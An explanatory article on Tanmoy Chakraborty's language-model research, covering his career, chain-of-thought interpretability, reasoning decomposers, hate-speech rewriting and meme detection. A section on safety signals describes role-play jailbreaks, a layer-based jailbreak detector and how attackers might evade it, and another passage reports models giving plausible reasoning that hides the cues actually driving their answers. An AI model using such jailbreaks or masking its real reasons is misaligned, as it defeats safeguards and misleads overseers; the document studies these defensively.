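# Tanmoy Chakraborty's research on language model safety and harmful content

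## Chakraborty's career, teaching and public views on AI

Tanmoy Chakraborty is an Indian computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, where he leads the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems (LCS2). The group studies language models, online social behaviour, including hate speech and false claims, and, more recently, mental health. Some of this research is AI safety in the narrow sense, while the rest comes from natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle human language.

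Most of the work is on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text from very large amounts of writing. Developers then tune these models to follow instructions and also give them safety alignment, which is training to answer acceptable requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is any technique that gets an aligned model to produce what it learned to refuse.

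### From citation networks to language models

Chakraborty's publication list at IIT Kharagpur begins in 2010 with studies of repeated words, fixed phrases and authorship in Bengali texts, several of them written with Sivaji Bandyopadhyay. For his doctorate, which he finished at Kharagpur in September 2015 as a Google PhD scholar, he studied networks, especially citation and co-authorship networks. He often worked on finding communities, which are groups of nodes more closely tied to each other than to the rest of the network. By 2016 he and his colleagues were also mining Twitter conversations about online sales promotions. His training in both language and networks was useful for this work because a social media thread can be studied as text and as a network.

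After Kharagpur he spent about a year and a half as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Maryland, according to IIIT Delhi's *Tanmoy Chakraborty*. He joined the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Delhi as an assistant professor in May 2017, became an associate professor in January 2022 and headed its Infosys Centre for AI. In September 2022 he moved to the electrical engineering department of IIT Delhi. These dates come from his own account in IEEE's speaker profile, *Tanmoy Chakraborty*.

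ACM iSIGCSE's *Keynote Speakers* (2025) introduces Chakraborty as "Chair Professor in AI", but the same biography explains that he is an associate professor who holds the Rajiv Khemani Young Faculty Chair. Wiley India's sheet for his textbook, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, still listed him as associate professor in August 2026. The bibliography dblp lists him as *Tanmoy Chakraborty 0002* to distinguish his papers from those of others with the same name.

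His descriptions of his research interests changed over these years. At IIIT Delhi he put network science first. A later ACM profile lists "explainable and tiny language models" alongside harmful content on social media, and the IEEE profile lists "frugal language models", with mental health among the applications. The Humboldt Foundation has sponsored him since May 2025 as a guest of Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and it lists his keywords as bias, hallucination, computational circuits and interpretability. None of these profiles explains the shift. A likely reason is that a network shows who passed a post to whom, but a person or a model has to read the post to judge whether it is hateful or false.

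LCS2 moved with him. In 2024 it was still a multi-institute group under Chakraborty and Md. Shad Akhtar, but it now describes itself as Chakraborty's laboratory at IIT Delhi. LCS2 lists natural language processing, social computing and graph mining as its fields and runs two branded projects, Parmanu and Manashi. Parmanu (the Hindi word for "atom") develops efficient model designs and compression methods so that capable language models can run on everyday hardware and be affordable to more people. Manashi builds tools for mental healthcare.

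Much of the funding listed in the profiles comes from industry. ACM lists Facebook, Accenture, LinkedIn, Wipro, Flipkart and Google as funders. NVIDIA awarded an academic grant in December 2025, and OpenAI awarded a mental-health grant in January 2026. Chakraborty also held a publicly funded Ramanujan Fellowship from 2018 to 2023. Several of the companies run platforms or sell models of the kind his laboratory studies. Such funding is common in this field, but it is relevant when reading the laboratory's results.

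### What he teaches about safety

The textbook, published in 2025, has 484 pages and covers topics from basic linguistics to AI agents. It describes two alignment methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimisation omits the second model and trains directly on the comparisons. A chapter called "Responsible LLMs" deals mainly with the sources of bias and how to reduce it, and a later chapter covers hallucination, the production of fluent but false text. The table of contents has no heading for jailbreaks, adversarial attacks or deliberate misuse, so readers would probably need another source to learn how safety training fails under attack.

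The book is more technical on interpretability. It presents the "residual stream" view of the transformer, the architecture behind most current LLMs. In this view, each word has a running list of numbers that passes up through the model's layers. Attention heads read from and write to that list, feed-forward networks transform it, and a final step turns the result into a prediction of the next word. Because each component adds its output to what is already there, a researcher can separate the contributions and ask how much one head mattered to one answer. The laboratory's study of chain-of-thought reasoning addresses questions of this kind.

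Chakraborty also taught *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) with Soumen Chakrabarti of IIT Bombay, a twelve-week course on NPTEL, India's public platform for free university teaching. It ran from January to April 2025 and enrolled 14,230 learners, of whom 3,992 registered for the optional exam. The course covered human feedback in week 8, interpretability in week 11, and bias and toxicity in week 12. His 2024–25 campus course, LCS2's *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), also had a lecture on interpretability. A 2026 course at IIT Delhi made the textbook required reading.

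In November 2025 Chakraborty received the ACM India Outstanding Contribution to Computing Education Award. When ACM (2023) announced an earlier winner, it said the award recognised "fundamental, innovative and impactful contributions" to the teaching of computing in India and came with a prize of 700,000 rupees from Microsoft Research India. In his keynote as winner, Chakraborty argued for a new curriculum. He said in the abstract that LLMs have made much of older language processing look unnecessary, but that students still need it to understand why the models work, where they fail and how to build them responsibly.

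### Chatbots as teachers of science

In *Thus Spake ChatGPT*, an essay for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Dutta and Chakraborty (2023) argue that the public should not come to depend on a chatbot as its only source of scientific knowledge. Their main reason is that a language model learns from the majority of its examples, and rigorous statements of a scientific result are a small minority of what people write about it.

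Dutta and Chakraborty asked ChatGPT a question that wrongly assumed spacetime is a Riemannian manifold, a space in which the squared length of any path step is positive. Physicists use a Lorentzian manifold, which drops that condition. ChatGPT did not flag the mistake and explained why the false premise was true. It also denied that the universe expands faster than light, then used such expansion to explain why some regions are invisible from Earth. On quantum measurement, it gave the Copenhagen interpretation and left out the many-worlds interpretation, although the two make the same predictions. ChatGPT cited no sources at the time, so a lay reader had no way to notice these problems.

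Dutta and Chakraborty concede that they picked their examples, and their essay doesn't report how often ChatGPT makes errors. A bigger problem for their argument is that they don't compare ChatGPT with what lay readers would otherwise consult. For most, that would be popular science writing, which is where Dutta and Chakraborty suspect ChatGPT got its misconceptions. A handful of conversations therefore can't show whether the chatbot leaves these readers worse off.

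Others emphasize the benefits more. In *The Notorious GPT*, Schäfer lists translation and large-scale dialogue with the public among the opportunities, and "wrongness at scale" among the dangers. A doctoral student writing for PLOS (2026) describes a vacuum-cleaner analogy for black holes that a twelve-year-old cousin understood, and concludes that generative AI can both help and obstruct. The complaint about missing sources is outdated, since chatbots now commonly search the web and link to what they find. The argument about majority opinion is still relevant, because the popular articles they link to can contain the same mistakes.

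### Hallucination and creativity

A year later, in *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, Chakraborty and Masud (2024) asked whether some hallucinations should count as creative. They concluded that it depends on the request. A sum or a list of capital cities has a correct answer, while a poem does not. Computer code lies in between, because a program can be inventive but can also be tested.

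They rightly separate hallucination from randomness. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable next word more consistently. If the model has assigned the highest probability to a wrong word, lowering the temperature makes that error more likely. Their example of a request to "draw like Dürer" is harder. By their account, a picture in some other style is a hallucination and an exact copy of a Dürer from the training data is not, but anyone making the request would want a new picture in his style. They suggest extending human-feedback training to subjective requests and social norms, and letting users choose how much coherence to give up for novelty.

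Oliver Bown argues against the general idea, though not this essay in particular, in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. He points out that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong, so creativity is a poor defence of inaccuracy. Chakraborty and Masud partly avoid this objection because they allow that a model with no hallucinations could still produce creative, if predictable, work. But that concession weakens the link they set out to explore, because it leaves open whether hallucination adds anything. The essay only proposes an experiment to test this, which would vary the prompts and the temperature, then ask people whether the more hallucinated outputs seem more creative. *Kaleidoscopic AI* (2026) includes the Promethean dilemma in its overview of research on AI creativity.

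Chakraborty and Masud write in the essay that generative systems have no inherent ability to get around human checkpoints, and that adversarial prompts come from people, not from the model. That has not held up, because researchers now routinely use one language model to write jailbreaks for another.

### The case for smaller models

Chakraborty's most developed public position is that the field should stop treating growth as the main route to better models. Goel, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) argue this in *Position: Enough of Scaling LLMs! Lets Focus on Downscaling*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They start from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. In the best-known early version, loss falls roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.08,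 so doubling a model's size cuts its loss by about 5%.

Carbon emissions don't level off in the same way. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. If the hardware, data centre and electricity supply stay the same, the energy used and the share of the chips' lifetime consumed are both proportional to that number. Emissions are therefore proportional to N × D, so doubling the model's size doubles them if D stays the same. This part of the argument is sound under those conditions, but better chips or cleaner power change the constant of proportionality.

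Goel and colleagues' headline figure is not sound. They say that a 10% improvement in performance requires about "329%" more carbon, which they calculate as 1.1 to the power 12.5. That equals 3.29, which means 3.29 times the carbon, or 229% more. A worse problem comes one step earlier, where they assume that task performance is a linear function of loss, then drop the constant term and switch a sign in order to treat performance as a power of emissions. The scaling law only supports a claim about loss. With the data held fixed, cutting loss by 10% still takes about 3.7 times the parameters, and so about 3.7 times the carbon.

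In their alternative, which they call downscaling, developers prune one large trained model into several small ones by deleting weights or whole components, and select the most informative training data. They then train each small model further on one domain, mixing in enough general text to keep it from losing what it had already learned. An ensemble combines the small models' outputs. Goel and colleagues calculate that eight or more one-billion-parameter models pruned from LLaMA-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, would outperform the original using the same amount of computing.

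Nobody ran that ensemble for the paper. The result comes from combining two published formulas, one for the loss of a pruned model after further training and one for the gain from ensembles. The second is based mainly on convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition. The pruning formula also gives odd results as printed. With the constant that Goel and colleagues use, the penalty factor is about 2.1 for a copy that has lost half its weights, but about 1.2 for one that has lost seven-eighths. Yet they say that heavier pruning raises the initial loss, so there is little reason to rely on the calculation until somebody tests it.

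The best evidence against the example is in the paper's own discussion of opposing views. Jin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model gets much worse at recalling facts once pruning removes more than 30% of its weights, though it can still learn a task from examples in the prompt after losing 60 to 70%. Cutting a model from eight billion parameters to one billion removes more than 87%. Pruning also requires someone to have paid to train the large model first, as does distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Frontier models have kept improving since the paper appeared, though not only by getting larger.

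A more modest version of the position still holds. Goel and colleagues cite better-trained models of 1.2 to 2.4 billion parameters that rival models of 7 to 13 billion, and a small model may well be the sensible choice for a known task on limited hardware. Researchers at IIT Madras are thinking along similar lines and published a separate "Frugal AI Framework for India" in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026).

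Chakraborty appears to have said very little publicly about regulating AI. The two essays and the position paper recommend ways to design, train and study models, but none of them proposes a law, a regulator or a limit on development. No known interview covers his views on AI governance. He supports small models on grounds of cost, access and emissions, but this does not show what he thinks governments should do.

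## How language models reason and where safety training acts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. After predicting a token, the model adds it to the text and runs through all its layers again.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing each token. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, eases this limit because each extra token gives the model another pass through the layers and leaves a written result for later passes to use. The chain of thought may not match what happens inside the model, even though it looks like an explanation of the answer.

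### One question inside Llama-2

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced this process in Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. Their questions came from PrOntoQA, a dataset about invented creatures such as the "jompus". A model might answer a question about cats from memory, but it has to use the prompt to answer one about a jompus.

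One of their questions states that a jompus is wooden, that an impus is a jompus and that Stella is an impus. It then asks whether Stella is wooden. Six worked examples come before it, so the model knows what form the reasoning should take. Dutta and colleagues divide that reasoning into ten subtasks, each of which ends in one word:

| Step | Subtask | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a starting point | Stella |
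| 2 | Copy the fact about Stella | impus |
| 3 | Choose the next fact | Impus |
| 4 | Copy the fact about the impus | jompus |
| 5 | Choose to return to Stella | Stella |
| 6 | Infer what else Stella is | jompus |
| 7 | Choose the next fact | Jompus |
| 8 | Copy the fact about the jompus | wooden |
| 9 | Choose to return to Stella | Stella |
| 10 | Infer the property | wooden |

The model then writes "True", but producing that last word is not one of the ten subtasks. The study therefore explains more about how the model writes its reasoning than about how it gets from that reasoning to a verdict.

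To find the heads that mattered, Dutta and colleagues recorded what each head contributed during a normal run. They then replaced the heads' contributions at a chosen position with an average from other questions, and restored one head at a time. For the inference steps, they scored each head as (D − D′)/D, where D is the gap between the altered run's next-word probabilities and the normal run's, and D′ is the gap that remains after restoring the head. A score of 0 means that restoring the head closed none of the gap, and 1 means that it closed all of it. For copying, they measured how much of a head's attention fell on the word to copy.

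The groups of attention heads for choosing, copying and inferring overlapped heavily, though Dutta and colleagues had expected them to be separate. The heads selected for inference could handle all ten steps. Depending on the step, the researchers could knock out between 475 and 663 heads and still keep 88% to 100% of the model's correct predictions. The first choice and first inference steps were the most fragile.

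That leaves 361 to 549 working heads, or 35% to 54% of the total, which is large for a compact reasoning circuit. Removing heads with average scores did little harm, but removing heads with unusually high or low scores did much more.

Dutta and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that put each answer into the output, and traced their attention back to its sources. When the model has to write that Stella is an "impus", seven heads write the token "imp", and eight heads collect it from the question. When it has to infer that Stella is a "jompus", three heads write the token "j". Four heads collect that token from the question, and another four from the sentence the model wrote two steps earlier.

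These are the "parallel pathways" for which the paper is best known. They show that the model reads its own chain of thought, though more at some steps than at others. Some attention heads also pick up the right word from the worked examples, even though it plays a different role there. But the tracing follows attention without switching any pathway off, so it shows where the word was available and which heads picked it up, not how much the answer depended on each source.

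The other main finding is that the model's layers change function about halfway up. Dutta and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal representations whether the prompt linked two invented words, denied a link or left them unrelated. The classifier did best at layers 10 to 15, and a simpler linear one failed. From about layer 16, heads began to favour words that fitted the prompt over associations from training, and all the heads that wrote answers were at or above that layer. The lower half of the model seems to gather and combine information, and the upper half uses it to produce the next word.

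### How far the result generalizes

Llama-2 7B got the whole chain and the verdict right on only 35.9% of the fictional questions, compared with 52.5% of the questions that made false statements about real things, such as carnivores being spicy. Dutta and colleagues measured how removing heads affected the predictions that the full model got right. Their map therefore mostly describes successful steps, although the model usually failed at some point in the task.

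The experiments also left out the role of the feed-forward networks and used worked examples to fix the form of the reasoning. Ordinary questions draw on stored facts and allow many routes to an answer, so the same attention heads may well behave differently on them.

Related work supports the general picture more than the exact numbers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes several studies in which lower layers find relevant facts and higher layers use them. One covered both GPT-2 and LLaMA models. Another group found "iteration heads", which use a model's earlier steps to produce the next one. These findings don't show that layer 16, or the halfway point, is special in other models.

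The survey also overstates the 2024 result. Pan and colleagues use "functional rift" for a split between solving a problem directly and working through it step by step, whereas Dutta and colleagues used it for the change between lower and upper layers. The survey also credits Dutta and colleagues with the idea that a chain of thought is a "lossy projection" of the model's internal state, but that phrase is not in their paper, and they did not measure how much a chain leaves out. In the Stella example, the pathways collect the same word from two copies of the same fact, which is redundancy but far less than solving the whole problem by a hidden shortcut.

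### When the written steps matter

A more direct test is to put a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer on school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

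| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning matters more as a task gets harder for the model. The clearest evidence comes from MMLU, where the question format stays the same across subjects and Gemma's rate ran from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Early mistakes also did more damage than late ones, with average rates of 33.5% and 22.5%.

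They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of error. These figures need care, because the type of error clearly matters a great deal on some tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while a misleading statement in words did so 18.6% of the time. The BIG-Bench Hard rate is probably too high. In a random sample, two human annotators put it at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The three tests stayed in the same order by the annotators' rates, with 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K.

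"Decorative" is also a strong word for the easy cases. A model that recovers from a bad step could do without that step, but it still had the question and all its earlier steps to work from, and the rest of the chain may have helped. The parallel pathways in Llama-2 suggest how a model could recover, since one that can get a fact from the question doesn't need a correct copy in its own text. Neither study tests that connection.

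A model's stated reasoning is better treated as evidence about the answer than as a transcript of the computation. A reader can check whether each step is valid, and on hard problems a bad step is a good reason to distrust the result. A chain of valid steps gives much weaker assurance that the model had no other reason for its answer. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models changed their answers because of irrelevant cues, such as the order of the options, and then wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned those cues.

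### Dividing the work between models

LCS2 had already tried another way to make reasoning more reliable by dividing the work between different models. In *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023) built DaSLaM. Its solver was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which they could query but not retrain. Its decomposer was a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, small enough to train. This use of a small specialist model fits Chakraborty's later argument for downscaling.

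The solver first attempts the question. The decomposer reads the question and the attempt, then writes a list of simpler subquestions. The solver answers these in order, then attempts the original question again with the new answers in the prompt.

Training began with 7,000 examples of problems split into subquestions. Juneja and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. They added up five rewards:

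- the share of the question's nouns and numbers that appear in the subquestions (five out of nine, or about 0.55, in their example);
- whether the solver's answers match what the subquestions asked for;
- whether the operations come in the same order as in a reference solution;
- whether the guided reasoning is closer to that solution than the first attempt was;
- whether the final answer is correct.

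On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, DaSLaM raised the solver's accuracy from 41.6% to 54.5%. GPT-4 scored 50.4% with worked examples, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because DaSLaM's decomposer had trained on other AQuA problems. Most of the gain came from training the decomposer to break problems down. The solver still reached 53.2% when the decomposer worked without access to its first attempt, but only 45.4% when GPT-3.5, without this training, decomposed the problems. Access to the first attempt helped more in number theory, where it raised accuracy from 18.4% to 26.1%.

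DaSLaM wrote all its subquestions at once, so it could not adjust when the solver got one wrong. *LM²* (Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty, 2024) addresses this by adding a third model, a verifier, and asking one subquestion at a time. The decomposer also lists the concepts the problem requires. After each answer, the verifier chooses among nine labels, which describe the type of mistake, where it occurs, or that there is none. If the verifier reports a conceptual or procedural error, a misunderstanding or a mistake in the first step, the decomposer writes a new subquestion.

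The same labels provide the training signal. A correct answer scores +1. The penalty is 0.2 for a misunderstanding, 0.15 for a conceptual or procedural error, and only 0.05 for a calculation slip, because a calculator could fix it. A further penalty depends on where the mistake occurs, falling from 0.2 in the first step to 0.08 near the end. The total is then multiplied by γ^k, where k is the subquestion's number and γ is less than 1, so early subquestions count for more.

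Unlike DaSLaM's reward, this one has no term for answering the original question correctly. A decomposer could in principle earn a good reward by generating easy subquestions that don't help. The verifier's explanations can also be vague. In one example, the solver writes the third term of an arithmetic sequence as a + d when it should be a + 2d. The verifier correctly reports a conceptual mistake but doesn't identify the wrong formula.

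The scores below come from the LM² paper, and all three methods use the same solver. MATH contains competition problems, JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The MATH and JEEBench figures are unweighted averages of the paper's category scores.

| Test (% correct) | Chain of thought | DaSLaM | LM² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, seven topics | 19.3 | 27.0 | 35.1 |
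| JEEBench physics and maths | 12.7 | 20.4 | 22.9 |
| JEEBench chemistry | 20.1 | 12.4 | 32.3 |
| MedQA | 50.3 | 50.1 | 57.1 |

The gain on MATH is substantial, and the chemistry and medical results show that a decomposer trained on mathematics can help in other subjects. Removing either the verifier or the list of concepts lowered the JEEBench scores, most of all in chemistry. The paper's abstract reports a 9.7-point gain on MedQA, but the results table shows a gain of 4.8 points over the best competing method.

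The small improvement in physics and maths is also doubtful. The 2023 paper reported clearly higher scores for DaSLaM in three of those eight categories. With those earlier scores, DaSLaM averages 23.7%, slightly more than LM².

Models trained to reason at length now do much of this work. A single model can break up a problem, try an approach, detect a mistake and start again within one chain of thought. Leading models solve nearly all MATH-style problems, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest. Separate verifiers can still be useful, because a model that checks its own work may repeat its mistake.

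The DeepSeek model in Jia and Mu's study is a limited example of the change. It learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, and it followed planted errors much less often than Gemma or Llama did on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. However, Jia and Mu altered only the explanation that it writes after its long reasoning, and it may already have worked out the answer by then. They tested no model with 70 billion parameters or more, so their rates are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

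### Safety signals in the layers

In *SABER*, Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty (2025) found that safety behaviour is located mainly in the middle-to-late layers of the models they studied.

Defenders can use information from a model's layers to spot a jailbreak before the model writes anything. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tested this on eight open models in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, an independent study from the University of California, Riverside. They recorded the internal representations of harmless and jailbreak prompts at each layer, compressed each set of recordings into 20 underlying patterns, and trained a simple classifier on the result. The classifier reliably separated the two kinds of prompt from the early layers onwards.

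This is compatible with the finding about middle-to-late layers, because a model may encode what kind of prompt it has received well before the layers that shape its refusal. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer where the prompts look different does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks in their data also have a recognisable style, such as telling the model to play a character with no morals, and an early layer could detect that style without representing any harmful intent.

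They then used the detector as a defence. For each prompt, the system estimates the likelihood of a jailbreak at every layer and skips the layers where the estimate exceeds 0.7. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed, so that the original safety training could not explain the results. The defence stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved proper answers to 92 harmless prompts.

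A jailbreak counted as stopped even if the model produced broken or repetitive text instead of a sensible refusal. The results table has no row for the same model without the defence, so it does not show how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked without it. Most of the 22 that got through repeated role-play instructions throughout the prompt.

The test prompts came from the same public collection as the jailbreaks in the training data, although Kadali and Papalexakis kept the two sets separate. They did not test attacks that a program generates and refines automatically, which can look very different from hand-written role-play. An attacker who knew about the detector could also search for prompts that avoid triggering it.

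## Measuring, rewriting and answering hate speech

A jailbreak detector supports one decision, whether to step in, but a platform that finds a hateful post can delete it, limit its spread, ask the writer to reconsider, or reply. A yes-or-no label gives little help in choosing among these responses because it puts a nasty joke in the same class as a call for murder. A graded score of hate intensity separates the two and lets researchers measure partial improvement, such as when a rewritten post is still hostile but no longer calls for violence.

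LCS2's *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization* (Masud, Bedi and colleagues, 2022) introduced hate speech normalization, which means rewriting a hateful post to make it less intense while keeping its meaning. Their system, NACL, suggests a milder version as a person types, before the post goes public.

### Scoring and rewriting a post

Masud and colleagues started with 4,423 posts labelled hateful in earlier datasets. Two annotators scored each post from 1 to 10, and a third settled their disagreements. Posts scored 8 to 10 if they promoted hate crimes or violence, 6 or 7 if they consisted mainly of racist or sexist terms, 4 or 5 if they relied on offensive hashtags, and 1 to 3 if they used dark humour or implicit hate. The team also marked the stretches of words that convey most of the hate, called hateful spans, and produced milder versions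 of 3,027 posts. The other 1,396 either scored too low to need rewriting or had no explicit span to rewrite.

Take an invented post: "People from Northtown are filthy parasites and they've ruined the market again." NACL would handle it in three stages:

1. A neural network scores the whole post, say at 7. Posts that score 5 or less go no further.
2. A second network labels each word as the start of a hateful span, the continuation of one, or neither. Here it should mark "filthy parasites".
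3. BART, a language model suited to rewriting, replaces the span with something like "bad neighbours", and the first network scores the new version.

During training, BART's reward is 5 minus the rewritten post's score. If "bad neighbours" brings the post down to 3, the reward is 2. If BART writes "disgusting people" and the post still scores 6, the reward is −1. The training loss is BART's ordinary rewriting error plus 1 minus the reward, so if the two versions have equal errors, the milder one has the lower loss.

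The first stage worked fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between its scores and the annotators'. The paper also gives a typical error of 0.136, probably for scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which would make it a little over one point on the ten-point scale. It can't be 0.136 points on the ten-point scale, because with that correlation, nearly all the posts would have had almost the same score. The second stage was weaker, with an F1 score of 0.62. F1 falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms, and reaches 1 when it does neither.

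Twenty people then rated the rewrites. "Adequacy" in the table is mainly a rating of how much of the original meaning survived.

| Source of posts | Intensity after rewriting (1–10) | Fluency (1–5) | Adequacy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCS2's dataset | 4.08 | 4.38 | 4.16 |
| Reddit | 3.25 | 3.80 | 1.92 |
| Gab | 3.29 | 4.25 | 2.71 |
| Facebook | 3.20 | 4.05 | 2.60 |

The original posts from LCS2's dataset had an average intensity of 7.7, so NACL cut their intensity by nearly half, and it kept most of their meaning. On the other platforms the rewrites were mild and readable, but the raters thought they had lost much of the writer's meaning. This is a serious weakness in a tool that depends on voluntary use, because a person is unlikely to accept a suggestion that says something else.

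Wipro AI, part of the Indian technology company Wipro, helped run the user tests. In one test, 25 people typed in 100 hateful posts of their own, and the rewrites had an average intensity of 3.24. The paper's abstract describes the tool as "being deployed", but the paper later describes a prototype that Wipro AI was still testing. *HCDIR* (2023) took up the same task and added a step to detect whether a comment is hateful, which NACL leaves to another system.

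### The objection to softening hate

A softened post can still be hateful. One of the paper's examples changes a demand to kill an immigrant into a demand to punish them, and the annotators scored the result at 4. Milder wording might also help the same idea get past a platform's filters and make it more acceptable to readers.

Masud and colleagues accept that the rewritten text may still be hateful. They present it as a stepping stone for people who might change, not for those who persistently spread hate. They say other users eventually flag and report most of the persistent spreaders. They argue that asking for a completely harmless post could be too large a change and might backfire. They cite a Twitter experiment in which people who saw a prompt to reconsider went on to post fewer offensive tweets. This supports interrupting people before they post, but Twitter's prompt left the rewriting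 to users.

Their second argument is that milder posts spread less. They trained a model on Reddit data to predict a post's number of comments from features of its text, and it predicted fewer for the rewritten versions. No real readers saw the two versions. The reported significance (p = 0.0027) comes from ten random samples of the same collection, and drawing more samples would have lowered the p-value without adding evidence.

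Masud and colleagues ran three existing hate detectors on the original and rewritten posts and found that average confidence in the "hateful" label fell by 0.03, 0.26 and 0.03. But they counted only pairs in which the detector classified both versions as hateful. They don't report how many rewrites changed the label from hateful to harmless, which is the most useful number for judging the objection about evasion.

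How much this matters depends on who runs the tool. A platform that suggests the softer wording has already seen the original post and can take it into account, but it won't see the original if someone softens the post elsewhere. Masud and colleagues recognised this danger and restricted access to their paired dataset. The restriction offers little protection now, because a general-purpose chatbot can soften a post from a single instruction.

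### When the picture changes the meaning

Another limitation of the intensity scale is that it treats implicit hate as mild. A post without a slur can still do a great deal of harm, and memes often convey hate implicitly. A photograph of a rubbish tip and the caption "Northtown's new town hall" are each harmless, but together they insult everyone in Northtown.

LCS2 and its collaborators began by releasing a dataset of 3,544 memes about COVID-19 with *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021). *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added 3,552 memes about US politics and introduced a detector for both sets. Annotators labelled each meme as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful, and recorded whether each harmful meme targeted an individual, an organisation, a community or society as a whole.

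MOMENTA extracts a meme's caption and passes it, with the image, through CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Separate tools find faces and objects in the image and look up related topics, such as a politician's name or a film title. MOMENTA combines the faces and objects with CLIP's representation of the image, and the topics with CLIP's representation of the text. A final attention step sets the weight of the image and the text for each meme, since one may matter more than the other.

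The best image-only and text-only models correctly classified about 70% of COVID-19 memes as harmful or harmless. The best existing model that used both image and text reached 81.4%, MOMENTA 83.8%, and human annotators 90.7%. These results support the idea that a detector needs both. On political memes, MOMENTA scored 89.8% and the humans 94.4%. MOMENTA was less reliable on unfamiliar topics. Its average F1 score on COVID-19 memes fell from 0.83 to 0.76 when it had trained only on political ones.

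"Harmful" is a broad label here because it includes damage to a public figure's reputation. A meme that embarrasses a candidate during an election can qualify without being hateful or offensive. A platform that deleted every meme labeled harmful would remove a lot of ordinary political mockery. Pramanick and colleagues warn that others could use the dataset to moderate memes unfairly, and call for human involvement.

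Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024) focused on hateful memes in *SAFE-MEME*. Their main dataset, MHS, has 3,343 memes labelled as explicit hate, implicit hate or harmless. A second set, MHS-Con, has 1,238 memes in which the same picture appears with three captions, one for each label.

They built two detectors that write intermediate text before giving a label, much like a chain of thought. SAFE-MEME-QA writes questions about the meme, such as who the target is and what stereotype it implies, then answers them and takes the label from the answers. SAFE-MEME-H describes the meme in detail, then decides whether it is hateful and, if so, whether the hate is explicit or implicit. A later revision of the paper compares both detectors with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5. The table gives F1 scores, and the "overall" columns average the three labels.

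| Model | MHS, overall | MHS, implicit hate | MHS, harmless | MHS-Con, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MEME-H | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| SAFE-MEME-QA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| T5-large (text only) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

No model did well. SAFE-MEME-H was much better than the two commercial models at recognising implicit hate, but it called 68% of the harmless memes hateful. That is too many false alarms for any platform to let it delete posts automatically. SAFE-MEME-QA was more balanced, and moderators can check its reasoning.

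The text-only model's score is also a problem for MHS-Con as a test of how well models combine images and text. It beat every open model that Nandi and colleagues selected for comparison. They attribute this to obvious wording, since 64% of the test memes contain explicit hate terms or name a group. The design probably contributes too, because each picture appears with all three labels. A model therefore can't infer the label from the picture alone, though it often can from the caption. A stricter test would also keep the caption the same and change the picture.

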